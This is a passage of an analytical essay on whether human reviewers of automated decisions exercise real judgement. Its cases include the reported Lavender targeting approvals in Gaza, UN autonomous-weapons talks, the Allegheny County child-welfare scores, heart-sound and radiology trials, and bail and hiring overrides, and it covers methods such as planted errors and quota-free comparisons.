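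What happens to a case when nobody decides it also matters. Cigna paid for the nerve test before putting it on its list, and could do so again if it took the test off. This would cost money but wouldn't require any extra doctors. Likewise, a benefits office that keeps paying claimants until someone has read their files can switch off a faulty system on the day it finds the fault, though it will overpay some people in the meantime. If the office instead suspends payments until someone has read the files, the claimants at the end of the first day's queue will wait 40 working days for their money.

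## Approval of targets in war

If nobody approves a target in a war, there is no attack and the person on the list lives, whereas a benefits claimant may go without money if nobody decides the claim. That is the right outcome for anyone the machine has listed by mistake. But a commander may see the person on the list as an enemy fighter who will shoot at his soldiers tomorrow, so he has a strong reason to want the approving officer, who is his subordinate, to approve many targets quickly.

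The most detailed account of such an arrangement is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It describes Lavender, a system that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Abraham relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to find targets. He identifies them only by letters such as B. and E., and the military denies their main claims.

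### How Lavender marked people

According to the officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch (2024) found some support for this in public material. In a February 2023 presentation, a senior officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool that uses the same technology.

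The software starts with people whom the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group, finds what their data have in common, and looks for the same features in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200 describes a similar machine and suggests features such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or changing phones repeatedly, neither of which makes someone a fighter. Human Rights Watch points out that a high score creates a presumption that a person is a target, even though the laws of war presume that he is a civilian.

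B. said that the number of people Lavender marked changed whenever the army moved the score threshold, and that it reached 37,000 at its peak. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that Lavender was correct for 90% of them. The officers said the army then approved the lists for general use and asked staff to treat the output much like an order. Staff didn't have to find out why Lavender had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence.

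The 90% figure holds only for the threshold that applied when the staff drew their sample. Suppose 20,000 people score above it and 18,000 of them are militants. If the army lowers the threshold and adds 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 are militants, the list's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and the number of people wrongly marked triples from 2,000 to 6,000. B. said his unit lowered the threshold on days when it ran out of targets with high enough scores.

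### Twenty seconds for each name

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each marked person and approved dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from the voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake. He said he added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". Officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike would kill, but in the first weeks a fixed allowance for each low-ranking militant made this quicker too. One officer put the allowance at 15 civilians and another at 20.

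This check could catch only one kind of error. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man, all of whom would pass the check. Listening to the voice for two minutes instead of 20 seconds would not have caught these mistakes. Extra time would have helped only if the officer had used it to look at other evidence.

B. attributed the haste to pressure from his superiors. "We were constantly being pressured: 'Bring us more targets,'" he said, adding that people shouted at his unit. Another officer said that he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, which he had come to see as a problem for him to solve. Adding them seemed to him a serious decision only in retrospect.

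B. also trusted the machine, which he said had "proven itself". He said he had more faith in a statistical method than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Some of that trust was reasonable, since the army had tested a sample. His trust makes it hard to tell how many of his approvals were induced acceptance and how many came from automation bias.

The army's earlier practice allows a rough version of the counterfactual test. According to the officers, in previous wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer cross-checked the evidence of a target's rank before the strike was approved. The target list then had a few dozen names. This suggests that officers stopped checking because the list had grown and their superiors wanted results. But the targets had also become less important, and one officer argued that a junior militant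 wasn't worth the time it took to verify him.

### What the military denies

In a reply published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that helps analysts connect existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Under the IDF's procedures, a trained analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. A person's presence in the database can't be the only basis for attacking him. The IDF calls it "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them in breach of international law.

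| Claim | Who makes it | The military's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender exists and helps to identify militants | The military itself | Accepts this, but calls it a database |
| It marked about 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | Denies that such a kill list exists |
| Staff checked only that the target was male | Several unnamed officers | An analyst must examine every target independently |
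| The check took about 20 seconds | One unnamed officer, B. | The same |
| Superiors kept demanding more targets | One unnamed officer, B. | No specific answer |

Wide press coverage has added few witnesses. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's reporting does not independently confirm them. Human Rights Watch relied partly on media reports and could not document when and where the military used its digital tools.

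The officers and the IDF agree that a person acts after the machine makes its suggestion. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds their accounts partly compatible for this reason and raises the question of what analysis follows the suggestion. A written procedure can require an independent examination even if some officers spend only 20 seconds on it. But the officers also claim that the army allowed them to skip the examination, which directly contradicts the procedure the IDF describes.

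The officers also disagree on some points. In the part of the article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, E. said the mass bombing of low-ranking militants took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Other officers said the army didn't approve the general use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war. If E. is right, the period of 20-second approvals may have been short. Records of how long staff spent on each name could resolve much of this disagreement, but none are public.

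### Targeting in later wars

Other armed forces use software to find targets and ask a person to approve them. The Conversation quotes an American officer who was learning to use such a system and described agreeing with its conclusions as "Accept. Accept, Accept." The remark shows how quick approval can be, but not whether he felt able to refuse.

In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data. He said the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. His statement doesn't establish how long those people have to decide or how often they reject a target, and both facts are needed to tell whether they have real control or only a nominal review.

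Human Rights Watch reports similar gains in speed in Israel, where officers have said publicly that digital tools let them generate as many targets in days as they used to in a year. Unless the number of people who check targets grows at the same rate, each target gets less attention. An army could instead spend the time it saves on better checks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, accepts that AI could make targeting more precise but concludes that Israel used it more for speed than for accuracy.

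### The case for speed and earlier control

Armed forces have good reasons to hurry. If a rocket launcher drives away ten minutes after it fires and approving a strike takes fifteen, the launcher will escape and can fire again from somewhere else. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. In such cases a slow and careful review would lead to deaths, and an officer who approves quickly may be exercising the best judgement anyone could.

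This argument fits the reported use of Lavender less well. According to Abraham's sources, the army usually bombed the marked men at home, often at night, and a separate system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when a man arrived. The opportunity to strike might be brief, but his name had been waiting on the list, and staff could have checked days earlier whether he belonged to an armed group. The men's movements affected only the timing of the strike, so the hurry to identify them came from the demand for more names.

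A better defence of quick approval is that commanders exercise control before the approval step. They issue rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may use force. They also decide which people and objects count as targets, where and for how long an operation may run, and how much harm to civilians they will accept. By the time an officer reviews a target, commanders have made most of the decision, and the officer only confirms that the target meets their criteria.

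There are good reasons to set the criteria for targets in advance. A commander who does this can consult lawyers and test the system on known cases, while an officer on a night shift can do neither. General criteria also treat similar people alike, whereas individual officers may be frightened or want revenge. Sometimes people can only exercise control early, as with some drones in Ukraine that can fly the last stretch to a target by themselves after jamming has cut the radio link. The pilot has to use his judgement when he chooses the target.

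Earlier control works best when the criteria closely describe lawful targets. Anything that flies towards a warship at three times the speed of sound is almost certainly a missile. A high Lavender score is much weaker evidence, because it measures how closely a person resembles suspected militants. Only someone who looks at the individual case can discover that a man gave his phone to his brother that morning.

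The criteria also have to stay fixed when the pressure rises. If B. is right, his unit lowered the threshold when it ran short of targets, so the demand for targets affected the earlier control as well as the approval. An army that relies on earlier control should therefore record who changed a threshold and why. It should hold that person responsible for the additional errors, because the officer with 20 seconds for each name had little chance of preventing them.

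### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment"

States disagree about how to describe the human role, and the wording affects whether a rushed or pressured approval would be acceptable. Article 36's 2013 explanation of "meaningful human control" requires an operator to have adequate information about the target. B.'s check would fail, because a man's voice reveals almost nothing about whether he is a militant. A quota is harder to rule out, as in the benefits office. An officer with the full file and an hour to read it could meet all the 2013 requirements and still approve a target she doubts because her commander expects ten a day.

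The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to "meaningful human control". Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgement. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that no single level of judgement suits every situation. This flexibility is useful because a rule requiring several minutes of thought would make missile defence impossible.

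The formula would probably permit both approvals. It mainly concerns how systems are designed, and a system can allow an officer to exercise judgement even if her commander gives her no time for it. The word "appropriate" could rule out 20 seconds for identifying a person at home, but the directive sets no minimum and the department decides what is appropriate. The directive also deals with weapons, and a database that suggests names to an analyst isn't one, so the requirement may not apply to it.

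### The UN talks

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have tried to bring these positions together. Their expert group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It says states should ensure this by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can carry out autonomously. It also says operators should be able to deactivate the weapon in time. These are mostly forms of earlier control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked during the talks whether people could exercise judgement and control before a system selects its target.

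The draft calls for a human assessment of legal obligations, understandable interfaces, training, and measures against automation bias, all of which would help an officer in B.'s position. However, it does not address the number of targets an officer must approve, the minimum time for each, or what happens to an officer who refuses.

The draft also covers only weapons that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". Lavender falls outside this definition if an officer approves each name. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a treaty, agrees that Israel's tools are not autonomous weapons, because a person decides on each attack. This gives militaries an incentive to avoid the rules for autonomous weapons by adding an approval step, even if the officer has only seconds to complete it. The draft doesn't define "intervention", so one could argue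 that such an approval doesn't count.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version affirms the need for human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The group removed references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, and dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of explainability and traceability matters most for approving targets. An officer who can't find out why a system chose a target has little basis for rejecting it, and investigators need a record to find out what the officer knew.

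Some states also read the remaining words narrowly. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and should not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Existing law does require attackers to take all feasible precautions, and approving a target without an easy and obvious check could breach it. But what is feasible depends partly on the circumstances, and a commander who creates a shortage of time may then cite it as one of them.

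The review conference in November 2026 gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews reports. Supporters of a treaty had hoped the conference would settle more. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. In a UN General Assembly committee that October, 163 states had supported negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the missed opportunity.

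Even the stricter proposals might not apply to an officer like B. The ICRC (2026) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people. This would prohibit a drone that hunts people on its own, but not a bomb that a pilot drops on a house after a person has approved the target's name. To cover such approvals, the instrument would have to apply to targeting software as well as weapons. It could then require officers to look at evidence beyond the machine's score, and forbid commanders to set quotas for approving targets.

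### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A similar gap appeared in a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. In early 2026 the Department of Defense wanted to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic later challenged the designation in court.

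Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without any human involvement. He argued that current AI systems weren't reliable enough for this, but supported partly autonomous weapons such as those in Ukraine. The department said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, and objected to a private company deciding how the military could use the company's technology.

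Both positions would allow a 20-second approval. Under Anthropic's exception, an officer who approves each name is still in the loop, so the weapon isn't fully autonomous. Under the department's wording, the approval only has to be lawful, and no law sets a minimum time or forbids a quota. The exception would still limit how far a military can expand its attacks, because a person must approve each target. But at 20 seconds each, one officer can approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift.

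## Telling pressured acceptance from justified agreement

Organisations accused of rubber-stamping usually answer that a person approved every decision. UnitedHealth says only physicians deny coverage, and the Israeli military says an analyst examines every target. If an organisation records only whether reviewers accepted each output, its managers can't check such a claim any better than outsiders can. The easiest figure to calculate from those records is the agreement rate, the share of outputs that reviewers accepted.

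### What 98% agreement can mean

Suppose reviewers decide 1,000 cases and override the tool in 20 of them, which gives an agreement rate of 98%. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, it made 20 errors, and the reviewers may have caught them all. If it is wrong in 10%, it made 100 errors, so at least 80 got past the reviewers. Reviewers can also override a correct output, which adds an error. For yes-or-no decisions, the possible results are:

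| Tool's errors in 1,000 cases | Wrong decisions if all 20 overrides are right | Wrong decisions if all 20 are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 80 | 120 |

A lower agreement rate isn't necessarily better. Reviewers who overrode 200 of the 1,000 cases at random would agree with the tool 80% of the time. If the tool had made 20 errors, they would correct about four of them and reverse about 196 correct decisions.

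To interpret the agreement rate, an office needs to know how often the tool is wrong. It can't learn this from the overrides, which are the same 20 in both rows of the table. Someone with enough time has to decide a random sample of the accepted cases again without seeing the tool's output. In a sample of 100, that person would find about eight errors if 80 had slipped through, and none if the reviewers had caught them all. The sample still wouldn't explain why the reviewers missed errors.

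The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wants organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO therefore doesn't treat frequent agreement alone as proof of rubber-stamping. Organisations can check whether reviewers have assessed the outputs in several ways, some much more convincing than others.

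### Reviewing time and correct overrides

Time per case is the easiest test, because software can log when a reviewer opens a file and when she decides. Very short times can rule out a real review, since nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, the average at Cigna. Longer times prove little, because a clerk may have a file open for six minutes and spend five of them on the phone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests looking instead at how review times change, for example whether they fall while the approval rate stays the same, or don't rise when the work becomes more complex.

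Average review times can also mislead. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager whose software marks job applicants green, amber or red. He was trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. If he spent ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and 15 seconds on each of 80 red ones, his average of 2.2 minutes would look reasonable. An office should therefore calculate the average separately for each kind of output.

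A more informative test is the share of overrides that prove correct. If 18 of the 20 overrides were right, the reviewers evidently had some skill at spotting the tool's errors. But this share doesn't measure how many errors were among the 980 cases they accepted. If the tool made 100 errors in all, the reviewers accepted 82 of them.

If a reviewer's overrides are always correct, that may even be a sign of pressure. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a reviewer who faces an enormous penalty disagrees only when she is certain. Without the penalty, she would act on weaker suspicions, so she would catch more errors, but a smaller share of her overrides would be correct. Grading reviewers on that share would encourage them to keep quiet about their doubts.

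### Planting known errors

An office can also put known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Mark Neely, who writes on technology and accountability, recommends this to executives in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), along with thresholds at which a person must decide instead of the machine. The ICO's *Human review*, a guide for organisations that use AI, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information only as an option to consider.

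Planted errors help to show whether the 98% agreement rate is justified. If reviewers catch 20% of the planted errors, and their 20 overrides of real cases were all correct, the tool probably made about 100 real errors (20 divided by 0.2). If they catch every planted error, it probably made about 20. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Reviewers could catch an obvious error, such as a birth year of 2031, and still miss most real ones. It is better to plant mistakes that the tool made in the past and somebody later corrected, with the names changed so that no real claimant loses money if a reviewer misses them.

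The office also needs enough known errors to estimate how often reviewers catch them. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 has a catch rate of 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. To get that many, an office will usually have to combine a whole team's results over several weeks.

The test measures how many errors reviewers miss under present conditions, but it doesn't show why they miss them. A missed error looks the same whether the clerk trusted the score or had used up her four rejections for the day.

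If managers punish reviewers for missing planted errors, they add another pressure. Reviewers may hunt for the test cases or reject anything that looks odd. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data to evaluate performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

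### Recording a judgement first

If a reviewer records her own view before she sees the output, the office can tell whether she had one and how much the output changed it. Haduong and Smith's two measures of reliance depended on such first answers. For numerical estimates, researchers use the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. If she first estimates 30, the software's estimate is 50 and she settles on 40, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she copied it.

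Suppose the clerk writes "keep paying", then sees the proposal to suspend payment and accepts it. The proposal changed her decision, which an ordinary log would not show. But it is still unclear whether she found the score persuasive or wanted to avoid the rejection form.

Pressure can also affect the first answer. If the clerk has 30 seconds for each file, her first answer may be little more than a guess. If she expects to have to explain every disagreement with the tool, she has a reason to write down whatever she thinks it will propose.

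### Taking the pressure away

The most convincing test is to have the same reviewers handle new cases with and without the target or deadline. For example, half the teams in an office could work without the quota for a month while the other half kept it, and then the two halves could swap. The tool, the screen and the mix of cases would stay the same, and both halves would receive planted errors of equal difficulty.

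Suppose the reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors with the quota and 70 of 100 without it. The quota accounts for 30 of the 60 errors they missed with it. The other 30 must have other causes, such as too much trust in the tool, the difficulty of the cases, or a pressure that the office left in place, like the rejection form. If they catch 40 with the quota and 45 without it, the difference could easily be due to chance.

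Only this test isolates the effect of outside pressure, because the others don't vary the pressure. They observe reviewers under one set of conditions, where trusting the system too much can produce the same short reviewing times, missed errors and changed answers as a quota does.

Habits formed under the quota may outlast a month without it, so the comparison can understate the quota's effect. Reviewers also remain under pressure if unfinished cases pile up during the trial and they know they will have to clear them afterwards. An office that can't run an experiment can compare decisions made early in the month with those made just before a monthly target falls due, though the cases themselves may also differ between the two periods.

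*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) both report experiments in which pathologists, doctors who examine tissue samples, relied significantly more on AI advice when they were short of time. This isn't always a mistake, because in *Stuck on Suggestions* time pressure clearly harmed the pathologists' unassisted work but had less effect when they had the AI's help. But when they gave in to wrong advice under time pressure, their performance fell further than the lack of time alone would explain. An office should therefore compare how many errors reviewers catch, not just how often they follow the tool.

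### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, served as an unintended planted-error test. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that displays a risk score from 1 to 20. The score combines predictions of whether a child will be placed outside the home and whether someone will call about the child again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

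Because of the fault, some database queries returned zeros instead of facts about the family, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the displayed ones. They examined 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate. If staff had simply deferred to the tool, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct score.

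In fact, when the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Later decisions suggest that staff chose well. Among the investigated families in that range, the county accepted for services more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were still using the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the reports that it would have labelled mandatory. Once they had it, they investigated 71%. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. So the tool influenced which families they chose to investigate, but they also used what they had learned from the call and the records.

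Staff resisted overstated scores less well than understated ones. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The investigations in that 57% were not necessarily all errors, since the call itself may have justified a visit. The approval rule may have contributed to the difference, since staff needed no approval to investigate a low-scoring family. They may also have feared missing abuse more than making an unnecessary visit. The data can't separate these explanations, and the understated scores may also have been further from the truth than the overstated ones.

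These real decisions about children are good evidence against the view that reviewers always defer. But they come from one county, where most displayed scores were correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could look up the correct records, had time to do so and had learned the job without a score. They couldn't test these explanations, and they wonder whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

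### Doctors and a failing AI

A trial published in November 2026 found much weaker resistance, even though the reviewers had no quota. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They describe the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked.

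The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its suggestions by hand so that it got steadily worse. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the heartbeat on the screen also came from a different recording.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI suggestion in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants accepted the wrong suggestion 42% of the time. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

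Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's suggestion. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so tiredness or harder recordings probably do not explain the decline. Once the AI's reliability fell to 60%, participants' answers with its help were less accurate than this group's first answers. Recording a first judgement therefore revealed the harm but did not prevent it. In the last block, this group's final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the suggestion first.

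The first group also became less confident in their first answers, although these were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves rather than the machine.

The earlier experiment with 27 radiologists supports the same conclusion. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the system gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

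Removing a quota would therefore probably leave many errors uncorrected, but an office can't estimate how many from either experiment. The 42% includes heart sounds that participants would have misjudged without any suggestion, and few working systems fail as quickly and completely as this one. The trial covered a single task in a laboratory, without a patient to examine. It also had no group working under a quota, so it doesn't show that quotas are harmless.

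The hotline staff had information that the fault had not affected, which may explain why they resisted errors better than the heart-sound participants did. Someone who listens to the same recording the AI judged can check its judgment only against her own hearing. An office that abolishes its quota should therefore also make sure that reviewers can check the output against separate evidence.

### Records that a deployer has little reason to keep

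To run these tests, a deployer would have to keep the following for each case:

- the output exactly as the reviewer saw it, with the version of the tool and any threshold in force
- the times at which she opened the file and decided, and the documents she opened
- her final decision and her reasons, with her first judgement if the office asks for one
- her target that day, how many cases she had already decided and how many were waiting

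It would also need the results of the planted errors and of an independent check on a random sample of accepted and rejected outputs. Nobody can reliably reconstruct all of this later. For the months before the tool was in use, De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the correct scores, but not the faulty scores the tool would have displayed.

Records of targets and workload are especially important because without them nobody can connect a decision to the pressure behind it. The ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. But even a complete log of this kind could omit that a reviewer had three minutes left to reach her quota.

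Collecting the data costs money because planted errors take up reviewers' time and lifting a quota slows the work. The results may lead to larger costs. If the tests show that reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the deployer may have to hire more reviewers, and it will have created evidence that the people it has wronged could use against it. In the Lokken case, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it evaluated and disciplined its coordinators.

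Employers who don't measure their human reviews can keep believing that the reviews work. When the ICO examined automated recruitment tools, most employers said the tools only supported human decisions. The evidence indicated that many rejections were in practice automated, and employers could not consistently show how they had kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. An employer who timed those rejections would have to find more staff or admit that the software was making the decisions, which brings extra legal duties.

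The incentive is stronger where the deployer pays for the errors. A bank loses money when a reviewer approves a bad loan, so it will want to know how many get through. A benefits office has less reason to check, because wrongly stopping a payment saves it money, at least until the claimant appeals.

Reviewers may object to the records too, since a log of every click can easily become another target for them to meet. A deployer can reduce that risk by having someone outside the reviewers' chain of command run the tests and report results only for whole teams. The tester's independence also matters for the findings. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) presents a tool, developed with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, that maps who is responsible for what when an organisation introduces decision software. The paper warns of a possible conflict of interest if the people who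 evaluate the software also have other tasks connected with it. A manager who set the quota would clearly have such a conflict.

The Allegheny study was possible because the county had kept the scores it displayed and was open about the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that such faults are fairly common but that organisations don't usually disclose them.

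## When limiting human discretion improves decisions

Hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted many of the wrong scores that a faulty tool gave them, but some reviewers elsewhere have overridden correct outputs so often that following the system would have produced better results. In such cases, a penalty for disagreeing could, in principle, improve decisions.

For a yes-or-no decision, an override is right only if the tool was wrong. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, overriding helps only when reviewers are right in more than half of the cases they override. The more accurate the tool, the harder this is. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, reviewers have to find cases in which it is more than five times as likely to be wrong as usual, and if it is wrong in 2%, more than 25 times as likely. The threshold changes if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, as in the bail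 example.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted success among earlier workers. Managers saw the rating but could still hire anyone they liked.

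Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training. Once a location adopted the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then looked for exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them. Managers who made more exceptions than others at the same location hired people who left sooner. People hired by a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average stayed 6% to 7% less time.

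The managers might have had good reasons that the test missed, such as unusually weak green applicants that month. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens and yellows who lost out to a red applicant stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the red applicant did. Greens who lost out to a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on. In the six firms with data on output per hour, frequent exceptions didn't bring in more productive workers either.

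The data show hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would look as if he had overruled the test. The result held in months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, when managers were less likely to run out of green applicants. The managers usually didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to more complex jobs, where a manager's impressions could be more useful.

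### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Judges' overrides have a similar record to those in hiring, although jailing the wrong person is a more serious mistake than hiring someone who soon leaves. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest. It recommended jail for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

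A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, which isn't an error of prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare her with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they ask how many would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores instead. By this standard, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random overrides would have.

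Comparing the judges with the algorithm requires an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of the most lenient judges. Without that estimate, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The weaker judges overreacted to events that had little to do with the defendant in front of them. After a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, they also gave demographic factors such as race far more importance than did the better judges, who paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and money.

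A judge who reads too much into weak evidence may decide better if a penalty for disagreeing with the automated recommendation makes her hesitate. This is the strongest reason to doubt that such a penalty always does harm. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a reviewer interprets her own evidence correctly. Under that assumption, anything that makes her ignore it leads to worse decisions.

### When people and AI work together

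Laboratory experiments suggest that the value of a person's final say depends on who is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People did better with AI than without it, but the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which researchers usually regard as small.

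When the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. When the person was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the same experimental design served for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

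They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, pressure to accept the AI's answer would have improved decisions about the hotel reviews and worsened decisions about the birds, even though the AI was equally accurate at both.

Newer AI has not changed this pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual ones. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of the models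 will be older than those now in use.

Patients don't always benefit when their doctor has access to a strong model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians who could consult a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. According to *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, a model built for reasoning has since outperformed physicians in several tests, including some with real emergency cases. But the same article cites a study in which a model's help improved doctors' diagnoses. As models improve, they will probably outperform people at more tasks, and the case for letting people overrule them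 on those tasks will weaken.

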